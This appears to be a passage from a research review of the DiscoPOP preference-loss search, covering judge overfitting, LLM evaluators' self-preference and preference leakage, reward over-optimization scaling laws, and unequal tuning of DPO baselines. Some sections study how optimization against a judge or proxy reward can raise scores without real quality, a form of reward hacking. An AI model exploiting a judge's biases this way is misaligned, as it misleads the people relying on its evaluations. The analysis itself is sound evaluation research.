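Selecting losses by a judge's score probably overfits to that judge to some degree, because the search keeps whatever the judge scores highly, whether or not anyone else would value it. The published DiscoPOP results can't show how large this effect was, because most of the later tests used another GPT-4 model as the judge, and none had a different judge regrade the MT-Bench answers.

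### What counts as overfitting to a judge

A loss has overfitted to a judge if part of its advantage disappears when another competent judge, or a group of people, grades the same answers. Overfitting differs from the winner's curse, which disappears when the same judge grades a retrained model. It is also broader than a bias towards length or any other single trait, because it covers everything the judge overrates, including traits nobody has identified.

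A judge's score for a loss has four parts:

score = quality + shared error + private error + noise

The shared error is the part that related judges would also make, and the private error is specific to this judge. Suppose, for illustration, that quality and the two errors vary independently across 100 losses, each with a standard deviation of 0.05 points, and that repeated runs have removed the noise. The top loss will then lead the average by about 0.22 points. Under a related judge, 0.14 points of this lead would remain, but only 0.07 would remain under an unrelated judge or a group of people. Checking a result with a second judge from the same family can therefore make it look more reliable than it is.

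### Where GPT-4 appears in the search

GPT-4 models did most of the work in the search by Lu and colleagues, and most of the checking:

| Step | What did it |
|---|---|
| Proposing the losses | GPT-4 |
| Rating part of the preference data | GPT-4 |
| Scoring MT-Bench, the selection signal | GPT-4 |
| Judging AlpacaEval 2.0 | GPT-4 Turbo, which also wrote one of the two sets of baseline answers |
| Judging the Reddit summaries | GPT-4 |
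| Scoring the film reviews | A sentiment classifier |

GPT-4 wrote the losses, but this matters little because the judge sees only a trained model's answers, not the code, and GPT-4 could use only the scores to work out which formula would produce answers it rated highly.

There is also evidence that a model can make progress by judging candidates it proposed itself. In *Duel-Evolve*, Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a small Gemma model write solutions to multiple-choice mathematics problems, compare them in pairs, and write new ones based on the winners. The model never saw the correct answers, but its accuracy rose from 57% to 90% in ten rounds and eventually reached 94%. However, mathematics problems have right answers, which are often easier to recognise than to produce. Karlekar and colleagues warn that their method will amplify a judge's systematic biases, especially in open-ended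 tasks such as dialogue, which MT-Bench tests.

GPT-4's preferences are more likely to enter the search through the preference data. One of the three sources of DPO Mix 7K is the UltraFeedback dataset (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). It contains 255,864 answers to about 64,000 instructions, and GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 was also one of the 17 models that wrote the answers. Four models picked at random answered each instruction, so GPT-4 should have scored its own answer on about 15,000 instructions (computed from these figures).

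Cui and colleagues used weak and strong models from the same families, so that a family's style would not always go with high quality. A reward model trained only on GPT-4's ratings predicted human choices with an average accuracy of 67% across four datasets. The ratings therefore contain a good deal of information about what people prefer, along with any GPT-4 biases that people don't share.

Lu and colleagues don't say how much of their data came from UltraFeedback. But they used the same preference pairs for every loss, including DPO, so a bias in the labels would change the ranking only if some losses passed more of it on to the trained model than others did.

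### Why the later tests share the judge's errors

If GPT-4 overrates some trait on MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo may well overrate it on AlpacaEval too. The later tests used new questions, so they protect against luck and against losses that happen to suit the 80 MT-Bench questions, but much less against errors that GPT-4 models share.

The AlpacaEval comparison with GPT-4 Turbo has an additional problem, because GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. If it favors its own answers, all the win rates will be too low, but a loss that makes a model sound more like GPT-4 Turbo may be penalized less than the others. The comparison with the starting model avoids this problem, though it uses the same judge.

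On the Reddit task, GPT-4 was again the judge, but people rather than GPT-4 had labelled the preference pairs used for training. DiscoPOP did slightly worse than DPO on three of the four measures. This would be expected if DiscoPOP's advantage came partly from fitting GPT-4's preferences in the labels, but the task also changed, and the differences were small.

The film-review test is the exception. Its sentiment classifier makes mistakes, but there is no obvious reason for them to match GPT-4's preferences, so DiscoPOP's good results there are evidence that it didn't succeed only by matching those preferences. The results are weak evidence of its value for a chatbot, though, because the classifier measures only how positive a review is.

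DBAQL came first on MT-Bench but fell below DPO on AlpacaEval. Overfitting to the MT-Bench judge could explain the drop, but so could differences in the questions, the grading method and random noise, and the two judges are closely related. To isolate the judge's effect, an unrelated judge could grade the original MT-Bench answers. For the 11 models in the results table, this would take 1,760 grades and cost about $0.44 to $7.30 at the 2026 prices given earlier.

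### Do judges favour their own answers?

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, seeing each pair in both orders. For any two of the models, their average preferences for their own summaries over the other's added up to more than 100%. If two models each prefer their own summaries to the other's 60% of the time, at least one must be overrating its own.

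GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries changed along with their ability to recognise them. This suggests that recognition causes the preference, although the researchers acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove it.

A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, factual and coding questions with checkable answers. On mathematics questions where exactly one of two answers was correct, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred it 86% of the time. Strong models made fewer mistakes than weak ones, but were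 more likely to prefer their own answers when those were wrong. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced this problem.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) dispute the usual explanation for such results. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, they point out that a judge may choose a wrong answer because it can't solve the problem, regardless of who wrote the answer. They repeated four earlier studies with a control, replacing the judge's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. If the judge favours that answer just as often, self-preference can't be the reason. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after they subtracted the control.

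The GPT-4 result on summaries did not hold up in the replication. GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries a little under half the time, and chose other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often. These figures come from only 59 and 104 comparisons. GPT-5 also determined which summaries were inferior, so the replication relies on a judge from GPT-4's family.

Some models still favored their own answers. On AlpacaEval questions, Gemma 2 9B chose its own inferior answers 23 points more often than other models' inferior answers, and Qwen2.5-32B did so 12 points more often. The three smallest Qwen models showed no such preference. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that self-preference exists but that earlier studies overestimated it and often misranked the models that show it most.

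None of the candidates in the loss search was a GPT-4 model, so literal self-preference could affect only the comparison with GPT-4 Turbo's answers. The control result raises a different concern for a search, because judges often reward bad answers to questions that are too hard for them. Two judges that do poorly on the same questions could make the same mistakes, even if neither favours its own model family.

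### Do judges favour models trained on their output?

Preference leakage is more relevant to the search. It occurs when a judge favors a model that learned from the judge's own answers or ratings. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Preference Leakage*. In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the copies against one another.

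The leakage score shows how much better a trained model does with the judge it learned from than with the other judge. If the GPT-4o judge gives the GPT-4o-trained model a win rate of 62% and the Gemini judge gives it 38%, the average is 50%, and the related judge's figure is 24% higher than that. The score is the mean of this percentage for the two trained models. With GPT-4o and Gemini, the results were:

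| Source of the training data | Judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own answers | Same model | 23.6% |
| Answers from a model trained on the judge's answers | The original model | 19.3 to 22.3% |
| Answers from another model in the judge's series | GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.9% |
| Answers from a newer series in the judge's family | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro | 2.8% |
| The judge's choices between pairs of answers, learned with DPO | Same model | 5.2% |

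The DPO experiment is the closest to the loss search, in which GPT-4 rated part of the preference data and then judged the results. The experiment's leakage score of 5.2% corresponds to win rates of about 52.6% from the related judge and 47.4% from the other one, if the effect is symmetrical (our calculation). The bias is modest, but losses in the search often differed by less. The 5.2% may also not be far outside the noise, because the score was −2.7% when the researchers put example answers in the prompt without any training.

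The objection about hard questions is weaker here because a judge that guessed would give both models about 50%, which would push the leakage score towards zero rather than inflate it.

The judges were poor at recognising the models trained on their output, with accuracy between 30% and 53%, so they can favour such a model without recognising it. Style and formatting seem to matter more. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their distinctive style, the GPT–Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting reduced it to 9.8%.

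### Over-optimization and the pressure a search can apply

Over-optimization means continuing to raise a proxy score after the quality it stands for has stopped rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it with a "gold" reward model in place of human opinion. The researchers used a separate, imperfect reward model as the proxy for training and selection, and tracked the gold score. They measured how far the trained model had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, in units called nats.

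For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R = d · (a − b · ln d), where d = √KL

and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve rises, peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and returns to its starting value at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence (derived from the formula). A better proxy moves the peak further out. A recent revision of this work by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, takes into account how much preference data the proxy was trained on. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, its formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation.

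These studies optimized against reward models, which are usually smaller and easier to mislead than the language models used as judges, so the exact curves may not apply to judges. But judges are imperfect proxies too, and researchers have shown that benchmarks scored by judges can give worthless answers high scores.

Best-of-n selection, which takes n samples and keeps the one with the highest score, is the closest parallel to a loss search. Suppose that a search draws n losses independently from a large pool, and let u be the share of the pool that the chosen loss outscores. For a random loss, u is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence between the two distributions is

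∫ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For 100 losses, this is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats. The same ceiling applies to the trained models and their answers, because the judge does no further selection during training or answering.

Selecting a loss by a judge's score applies very little optimization pressure compared with training a model directly on that score, where the KL divergence has no fixed limit. Even choosing the best of 100 answers to every question applies more pressure, because it involves a separate choice for each question, while a loss search makes one choice for all of them.

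If a fraction p of losses produce models with some trait, the chance that at least one of 100 losses does is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. A trait that one loss in 10,000 produces has only a 1% chance of appearing, so a search of this size is unlikely to select a rare way of fooling the judge. But a trait that one loss in 20 produces has a 99.4% chance of appearing, and the search will select it if the judge rewards it enough.

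The 3.6 nats are a strict upper limit on selection pressure only if the proposals are independent. GPT-4 saw the earlier scores and could propose losses similar to those that had scored well, which can add pressure. The published log suggests that this added little, since GPT-4 often misread the scores. Noise in the scores also meant that some of the pressure favored lucky losses rather than ones the judge preferred. MT-Bench only put DiscoPOP on a shortlist of seven, which corresponds to at most ln(100/7), or 2.7 nats.

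### How a loss can amplify a bias in the data

The small number of nats may be falsely reassuring because it measures only the choice between losses. Each loss is then used in a full training run, which can move the model much further. If the preference data contains a bias that the judge shares, the search can overfit to the judge just by picking a loss that amplifies that bias.

Over-optimization can happen without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods such as DPO, which train directly on preference pairs. As the trained models moved away from their reference model, their win rates against human-written answers followed the same kind of curve as in reinforcement learning. This curve fitted the data with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Smaller models, and models held closer to their reference,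 relied more on simple features such as length. Adding a length correction to the loss didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

GPT-4 was the judge in that study, so its scores could reflect some of the damage. A GPT-4 judge in a loss search would likewise penalise a loss that pushed the model far enough to make its answers worse by GPT-4's standards. But it wouldn't penalise a loss for exaggerating traits that GPT-4 overrates in both the preference data and the final answers. In the DiscoPOP search, GPT-4 could have made the same error in both places.

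At the same β, some losses make the trained model follow the preference labels more closely than others do, so they pass on more of the rater's judgement, both good and bad. If the same model is both rater and judge, we can't tell from its score how much of a loss's advantage comes from the good judgement and how much from the bad.

Researchers could test whether a loss leads only because GPT-4 both labeled the training data and judged the results. They could train each leading loss on two versions of the data, with the same answers but with labels from either GPT-4 or people, and have several judges grade both sets of models. If a loss leads only when GPT-4 supplies the labels and also judges the answers, its advantage probably comes from biases common to GPT-4's labels and grades. If it leads with both sets of labels and with unrelated judges, this explanation becomes much less likely.

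### Using a different judge for testing

The simplest precaution is to select losses with one judge and test them with another. The leakage scores suggest that using a different version of the judge helps and that using a different model family probably helps more, though even a judge from another company may not be independent of the first.

Li and colleagues found large leakage scores between GPT-4o and Gemini and between Llama and Gemini, but near-zero scores between GPT-4o and Llama (−0.1% with Mistral 7B and 1.7% with Qwen2.5 14B). The score measures disagreement between two judges, so it is near zero when they share the same biases as well as when they have none. GPT-4o and Llama probably share biases, since they disagree with Gemini in similar ways. A Llama judge would then be a poor check on a search that used GPT-4o, whereas a Gemini judge might reveal overfitting to GPT-4o.

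A better way to choose a test judge is to have people label a few hundred pairs of answers and see where each judge goes wrong. The best test judge is accurate and makes different mistakes from the selection judge. It should also play no part in choosing the winning loss.

### Judge panels

Averaging several judges removes errors that differ between them but leaves those they share. If each judge's error has variance v and the correlation between any two judges' errors is r, the average of k judges has an error variance of

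v · [r + (1 − r)/k]

With a correlation of 0.6, three judges reduce the variance by 27%, eight reduce it by 35%, and no number can reduce it by more than 40%. This helps explain why a majority vote of eight judges did so poorly in the study of advertising described earlier.

Agreement within a panel can therefore be misleading. Roytburg and colleagues had a panel of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 judge which open-ended answers were better, and the three models agreed closely. The researchers caution that the panel's verdicts may still contain biases unrelated to authorship, and recommend human labels for future work.

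A panel of judges is still worthwhile during a search, because a loss can't win just by matching one judge's biases. The panel is most useful if its members come from different model families and the search records their scores separately. A loss that one judge ranks first and the others rank in the middle is more suspect than one they all rank second.

### Calibrating a judge against people

Human labels can also correct a judge's scores. Li and colleagues tested several corrections on pairs of answers that people had already compared. One answer in each pair came from a relative of GPT-4, such as Vicuna, and GPT-4 was the judge. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured its relative than wrongly favoured the other model:

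| Correction | Difference between the error rates, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the answers | 18.7 |
| Automatic calibration | 20.7 |
| Calibration with a separate set of examples | 7.3 |

Only calibration with separate examples greatly reduced the bias, and about 40% of it remained. Paraphrasing had no effect here, although rewriting the answers had roughly halved the leakage score in the earlier experiment. The two experiments used different judges and ways of rewriting, which may explain the different results, but the inconsistency means that paraphrasing isn't dependable.

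In a loss search, the calibration examples need to include answers from models trained with the losses being compared, because making the same correction to every loss's score doesn't change the ranking.

Calibration also does little to reduce the number of human labels needed when the models being compared are similar. Suppose that people and the judge each choose one of two answers, and that the judge has graded a very large number of pairs. If the judge agrees with people 85% of the time, combining its verdicts with a smaller set of human labels can cut the number of labels needed for a given precision by about half. At 70% agreement, which was GPT-4's rate on the closest models in the original MT-Bench study, the reduction is only 16%. We calculated both figures for evenly matched models and the best possible weighting. The models in a loss search are about that similar, so researchers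 might as well ask people directly.

Human comparisons would be needed only at the end. Detecting a true win rate of 55% against DPO, with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 780 of them. That would be far too many for each of 100 candidates, but it is about a quarter of the votes the MT-Bench study collected. The comparisons should cover several training runs of each loss.

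## Were the human-designed losses tuned as well as they could be?

The human-designed losses were not tuned as well as they could be. Lu and colleagues trained each of them with a single configuration, but tried about 100 new losses with that same configuration and kept the best. Some of the discovered losses' small lead over DPO could therefore come from settings that happened to suit them. When researchers tune every loss with equal care, most DPO-like losses score within a few points of one another.

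Tuning a loss means choosing its hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training starts, such as β, the learning rate (which controls the size of each weight update) and the number of passes through the data. Researchers tend to tune new methods more than old ones. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe a common practice of searching for a new method's best settings and comparing the result with a baseline at its defaults.

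Uneven tuning has misled researchers in other parts of machine learning. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) found that the LSTM, a network design from the 1990s, outperformed newer designs thought to be better once it was retuned. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2018) found that most variants of a popular type of image generator could reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts.

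### One recipe, two effects

In the loss search, Lu and colleagues used the same settings for every loss: a β of 0.05, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and two passes through the training data. They kept these settings for the Reddit summaries, although the task and data were new.

The recipe gave DPO an advantage over the other human-designed losses, because it came from a published DPO model whose makers had presumably tried several settings. β has a different effect in each loss. At β = 0.05, the squared loss raises ρ only to 10 and pulls it back if it goes higher, and the hinge loss stops raising it at 20. DPO at ρ = 10 still pushes ρ up with three-quarters of its initial strength. Nobody checked whether 10 and 20 are good stopping points, so the scores of these losses may reflect the recipe as much as the losses themselves. This may also be true of KTO, which came last of the four on MT-Bench.

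DPO was at a disadvantage against the discovered losses, which were selected partly because they happened to work well at this β and learning rate. A candidate that needed a higher learning rate ranked lower, however well it might have done with other settings. DPO's settings came from earlier work, and the search never adjusted them. DiscoPOP's failures at very low and very high β in the film-review test fit this account.

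### Constants as hidden tuning

GPT-4's prompt specified a β of 0.05 and invited it to define extra hyperparameters as constants in its code, so it could retune DPO and submit the result under a new name. The clearest example is the "temperature" loss, which is DPO with β halved, and many other candidates were similar.

To see this, consider how a loss's push on a preference pair weakens as ρ grows. Near ρ = 0, the slope of a smooth loss f(βρ) is approximately

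f′(0) · (1 − k · βρ), where k = f″(0) / |f′(0)|

The optimizer, AdamW, largely cancels the constant factor f′(0), so early in training a loss differs from DPO mainly through k. DPO has k = ½, so a loss with a different k behaves at first like DPO with β multiplied by 2k. The exponential loss has k = 1, so at β = 0.05 it starts out like DPO at β = 0.10.

The table applies this to the human-designed losses and several of GPT-4's candidates. L is the logistic loss, H the hinge loss and E the exponential loss, and the middle column is our calculation:

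| Loss | Starts out like DPO with β at | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0 | 7.881 |
| L + H | 0.017 | 7.738 |
| L with temperature 2 | 0.025 | 7.869 |
| 2L + H/2 | 0.033 | 7.856 |
| L (DPO, two models) | 0.05 | 7.888 and 7.810 |
| L/2 + E/2 (CELL) | 0.083 | 7.925 |
| L² | 0.12 | 7.601 |
| Squared loss, as coded | 0.20 | 7.840 |

The approximation gets worse as ρ moves away from zero, where the losses also differ in the size of their gradients on badly ordered pairs. But it shows that the search effectively covered a wide range of β, while the loss labelled DPO stayed at 0.05. The scores show no clear trend. Without L², they span 0.19 points, about what noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 would produce. L² falls outside that range, either through bad luck or because its gradient keeps growing as ρ becomes more negative.

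PADLL, one of the two losses that did consistently well on the later tests, is also close to DPO. AdamW largely cancels its constant factor of 0.9, so in practice PADLL is DPO with half weight on pairs with negative ρ, which the model currently orders less well than its reference does. If a fifth of the pairs have negative ρ, their share of the total weight falls from 20% to 11%. This reduction amounts to one extra setting for DPO, though it may be a sensible precaution against wrong labels. Setting it to zero recovers DPO. GPT-4 chose 50% and tried no other value in the published log.

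DiscoPOP has its own constant, τ, which Lu and colleagues added after the search and fixed at 0.05, the same value as β. They suggest that future losses could have several separately tuned constants. A user who tuned τ and β separately would have two constants to adjust for DiscoPOP, compared with one for DPO.

Multiplying the loss by a constant changes little under AdamW, so such constants are a poor substitute for tuning the learning rate. The search therefore explored β indirectly but kept the learning rate and the number of training passes the same for every loss.

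### An equal budget for DPO

The missing control would tune DPO's settings with as many runs as the search used to test new losses. Trying every combination of seven values of β, seven learning rates and one or two passes would take 98 runs. We calculate that they would need about 300 GPU-hours, less than the search, because the half with only one pass would be shorter.

The best DPO model should be chosen in the same way as DiscoPOP, by taking the seven settings with the highest MT-Bench scores, testing them on AlpacaEval, the Reddit summaries and the film reviews, and keeping one that does well on all of them. This would also remove much of the bias from the winner's curse, because both sides would get about a hundred chances to be lucky. The luck would not cancel exactly, since a grid of DPO settings is bound to include some that have no chance of winning. Settling the comparison would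 still require a fresh test with several training runs of each finalist.

If the tuned DPO model matched DiscoPOP, the search would have found nothing that an ordinary sweep could not. If DiscoPOP stayed ahead, that would be good evidence that its unusual shape helps. DiscoPOP should then get its own sweep, because its learning rate has been tuned no more than DPO's.

The best learning rate for a loss can vary widely between models. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), which proposes leaving difficult examples out of preference training, found that SimPO worked best at 8 × 10⁻⁶ on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and at 1 × 10⁻⁶ on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, with the same β. The paper also used a cautious way to compare methods with little tuning. On DPO Mix 7K, the dataset from the loss search, it tuned the learning rate for standard DPO and used the same rate for its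 own method. If that rate suited the new method poorly, the new method would be at a disadvantage, so a win is more convincing.

### The settings for DPO and SimPO in a later comparison

Alfano and colleagues tuned carefully where tuning took little compute. In their simulated robot tasks, they searched for the best hyperparameters for every combination of algorithm and dataset. In their language-model test, they used β = 0.05 for all methods and tested three versions of their new method, TA-MPO, but only one of DPO.

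A β of 0.05 is ordinary for DPO but far below the values other papers use for SimPO. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) and *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* both use 2, and Ahrabian and colleagues searched between 1 and 2.5. SimPO needs a larger β because it divides each response's log-probability by its length, which makes the numbers inside the loss much smaller.

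Suppose training widens the gap between the chosen and rejected answers from 0 to 1 in average log probability per token. With β at 2 and the margin γ at 1, the sigmoid weight on that pair in SimPO's gradient falls from 0.73 to 0.27, which gives harder pairs relatively more influence. With β at 0.05 and γ at 2, the weight falls only from 0.881 to 0.875 (both computed from the formula), so SimPO weights every pair almost equally throughout training.

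This also casts doubt on the one SimPO setting that Alfano and colleagues did vary, the margin. They tried five values on Gemma 7B with two preference datasets and reported these win rates, with length-controlled ones in brackets:

| Margin γ | DPO Mix 7K | Capybara 7K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.5 (26.1) | 27.5 (25.1) |
| 1 | 30.6 (25.4) | 27.5 (25.5) |
| 2 | 32.5 (25.8) | 28.0 (25.7) |
| 5 | 33.4 (28.2) | 27.0 (25.1) |
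| 10 | 33.6 (27.1) | 27.4 (25.0) |

They conclude that a large margin helps. But at such a low β, raising γ from 0 to 10 roughly doubles the gradient from every pair, and an optimizer of the AdamW type would cancel most of that increase. If they used one, the five versions should be almost the same loss. The Capybara results are consistent with this, since they show no trend, and the 3.1-point rise on DPO Mix 7K could be noise, given standard errors of about 1.6 points.

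The main comparison on DPO Mix 7K used the SimPO result for γ = 2, which was not the best of the five margins. With the best margin, TA-MPO (3)'s lead over SimPO falls from 2.9 points to 1.8, or from 3.3 to 0.9 with length control. On Capybara, TA-MPO (3) would still lead by more than 11 points on raw win rate. These figures don't show how SimPO would have done at β = 2.

DPO may also have been at a disadvantage because its learning rate was too low. Alfano and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷, the same rate as in the loss search by Lu and colleagues. But Lu and colleagues trained all of the model's weights, while Alfano and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and usually works best with a higher rate.

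### How much difference remains after tuning

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared eight losses with equal tuning. In each set-up, the researchers tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for every loss and compared the best results. ORPO and ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) normally mix imitation with preference training and have no β, so the researchers gave them a separate imitation stage and added a β.

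They call four of the losses pairwise, because these depend only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. The other four are pointwise, which means that they raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected one's separately. The table gives win rates in per cent, with GPT-4o judging summaries from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and Arena-Hard's judge grading an 8-billion-parameter one:

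| Loss | Type | Reddit summaries | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | | 35.6 | 2.6 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 |

On the summaries, seven of the eight losses are within 2.4 points of one another, a difference too small to detect with 500 test posts. On Arena-Hard, the four pairwise losses span 2.5 points and their confidence intervals overlap. The gap between the pairwise losses and the other four is more consistent. On every measure for the 8-billion-parameter model, the pairwise losses took the top four places. There are 70 ways to choose four losses from eight, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. Comparing the average of each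 loss's three best settings gave the same division on length-controlled AlpacaEval, so the division doesn't depend on one lucky run.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity. Training with a pointwise loss keeps changing the scores of a pair that is already in the right order, and part of that change can raise or lower all the scores for a prompt together. Such a shift doesn't reduce a pairwise loss, because the difference between the scores stays the same. The waste hardly matters on easy tasks, and both types of loss perform poorly on tasks that are too hard for the model. This explanation fits the small differences on summaries and on general instructions with a 3-billion-parameter model, but it remains a hypothesis.

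Even among pairwise losses, some differences remain after tuning. With Mistral 7B, SimPO scored 22.3% on Arena-Hard and another tuned pairwise loss scored 15.9%, and their intervals don't overlap. The paper's summary that all methods perform similarly to DPO or worse after tuning is therefore a little too strong.

The division matters for the loss search because every loss of the form f(βρ) is pairwise. That includes DPO, DiscoPOP and most of the other candidates, and pairwise losses tend to differ least from one another once tuned. The version of KTO in the search is closer to pointwise, and so is one of GPT-4's candidates, a logistic loss with separate terms for the two answers. They scored 7.603 and 7.525 respectively on MT-Bench, about 0.3 and 0.4 below DPO. Those gaps are large enough to suggest a real difference, though KTO's settings may also have lowered its score.

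### When a loss needs less tuning

Ahrabian and colleagues compared DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, their length-normalized version of DPO. They trained Phi-3 Medium on one set of safety and helpfulness data, tested it on another, and scored the answers with a reward model. The experiments took about 86,000 GPU-hours, roughly 215 times as many as the loss search used.

The three losses performed similarly at their best settings. DPO's answers beat the dataset's preferred answers 77.1% of the time, LN-DPO's 77.7% and SimPO's 79.5% (the last two computed from the published relative gains). In a direct comparison of the best models, SimPO beat DPO by 51.1% to 47.5%. Even this small lead may overstate SimPO's advantage, because its best result was chosen from almost five times as many runs. The grid contained 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO but only five values of β for DPO, with the same choices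 of learning rate and number of passes for both.

DPO fell behind the other two away from the best settings. Its performance dropped sharply from its best model to the one at the 75th percentile, and many DPO runs failed to improve on the starting model. An untuned comparison is therefore more likely to understate DPO's performance than that of the other two.

Needing less tuning is an advantage, as Ahrabian and colleagues argue, because few users can run a large grid. A loss that matched tuned DPO on the first attempt would be useful even if it never did better. But the search didn't measure how much tuning a loss needs, because it tested each candidate at only one β and one learning rate.

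### What matters more than the loss

Preference training itself makes a much bigger difference than the choice between tuned pairwise losses. In the Arena-Hard results above, DPO added 16.4 points to the imitation-only model, and the best pairwise loss added another 2.5. Model size also matters. Pairwise losses scored around 11% on length-controlled AlpacaEval with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and around 28% with the 8-billion-parameter one, which also came from a slightly older release.

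The training procedure can also affect scores more than the loss does. In a separate experiment by Gorbatovski and colleagues, ORPO scored 14.8% on length-controlled AlpacaEval in its original single-stage form and 24.1% with a separate imitation stage first. DPO scored 23.4%, so someone comparing it with the original ORPO would have credited the loss with a difference that came mostly from the procedure. In the main experiments, tuning β alone added another 3.5 points to ORPO and 8.3 to ASFT. On the Reddit summaries, it added 7.0 points to ORPO and 43.4 to ASFT. By comparison, DiscoPOP led Lu and colleagues' own DPO model by 2 points in length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo.

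Gorbatovski and colleagues trained starting models by imitation on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 conversations, and 10% was enough to reach at least 95% of the final performance. With less data, the ranking of the losses changed. DPO and IPO did best between 1% and 5%, and at 3% the usually weak ASFT overtook ORPO and SimPO. A search that uses a single starting model, as Lu and colleagues' did, could therefore pick a loss that suits that model but not others.

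The choice of preference data had a large effect in Alfano and colleagues' results. With the same model and settings, SimPO's raw win rate was 1.8 points above DPO's on DPO Mix 7K and more than 10 points below it on Capybara 7K.

### DiscoPOP against a tuned DPO

Gorbatovski and colleagues studied eight losses and Ahrabian and colleagues studied three, but neither group included DiscoPOP, so their results apply to it only by analogy. Alfano and colleagues discussed DiscoPOP as related work but left it out of their comparison.

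The closest thing to a test against tuned DPO is the film-review experiment, in which DPO got the same sweep of β as DiscoPOP and still performed worse. But the learning rate and the number of passes through the data (three) stayed fixed, the model was GPT-2, and the team that proposed DiscoPOP ran the test.

An independent test for chat models would be feasible. Giving DPO and DiscoPOP 24 settings each, the minimum in Gorbatovski and colleagues' study, would take 48 runs, or about 190 GPU-hours if each run used as much compute as one in the original search. If DiscoPOP behaves like most other pairwise losses, it would score within a few points of DPO at most, so most of the remaining compute should go into repeating each loss's best setting with new random seeds.

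## What happens when candidates are scored without a judge?

Searches that score candidates by a measured outcome have found losses that clearly beat human-designed ones on the task used for scoring. There is much less evidence that these losses work on other tasks. When Alfano and colleagues trained language models with losses they had found on a simulated robot, the most novel losses did poorly.

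A measured outcome doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Examples are a simulator's reward, the length of a delivery route, and whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. A verifiable reward is a score of this kind for a language model's answer. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a verifiable reward in POISE, a system that searches for reinforcement-learning algorithms for language models. *AutoPref* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched for preference losses that train neural networks to plan routes and schedules.

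| Search | What it varied | Score | Best result | Tests outside the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfano and colleagues | The shape of a preference loss | True reward of a simulated robot | 3,417 with 30% of labels flipped, against 2,049 for the best existing method | Other datasets for the same robot, then language models |
| Xia and colleagues | A reinforcement-learning algorithm | Correct answers to mathematics problems | 52.5, against 47.8 for the starting algorithm | None reported |
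| Gu and colleagues | A preference loss and the weight of each pair | Cost of the routes and schedules | Lowest cost of the preference-based methods in all 12 settings | Other sizes of the same problems |

### How the robot search worked

Losses of the form f(βρ) differ only in the outer function f. Alfano and colleagues also varied how the loss measures drift from the reference model. The derivation of DPO penalises drift by the KL divergence, which is where the logarithms in ρ come from. A mirror map is a convex function h that supplies other penalties. When a probability moves from y to x, the penalty is the gap between h at x and the tangent drawn at y:

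h(x) − h(y) − h′(y) · (x − y)

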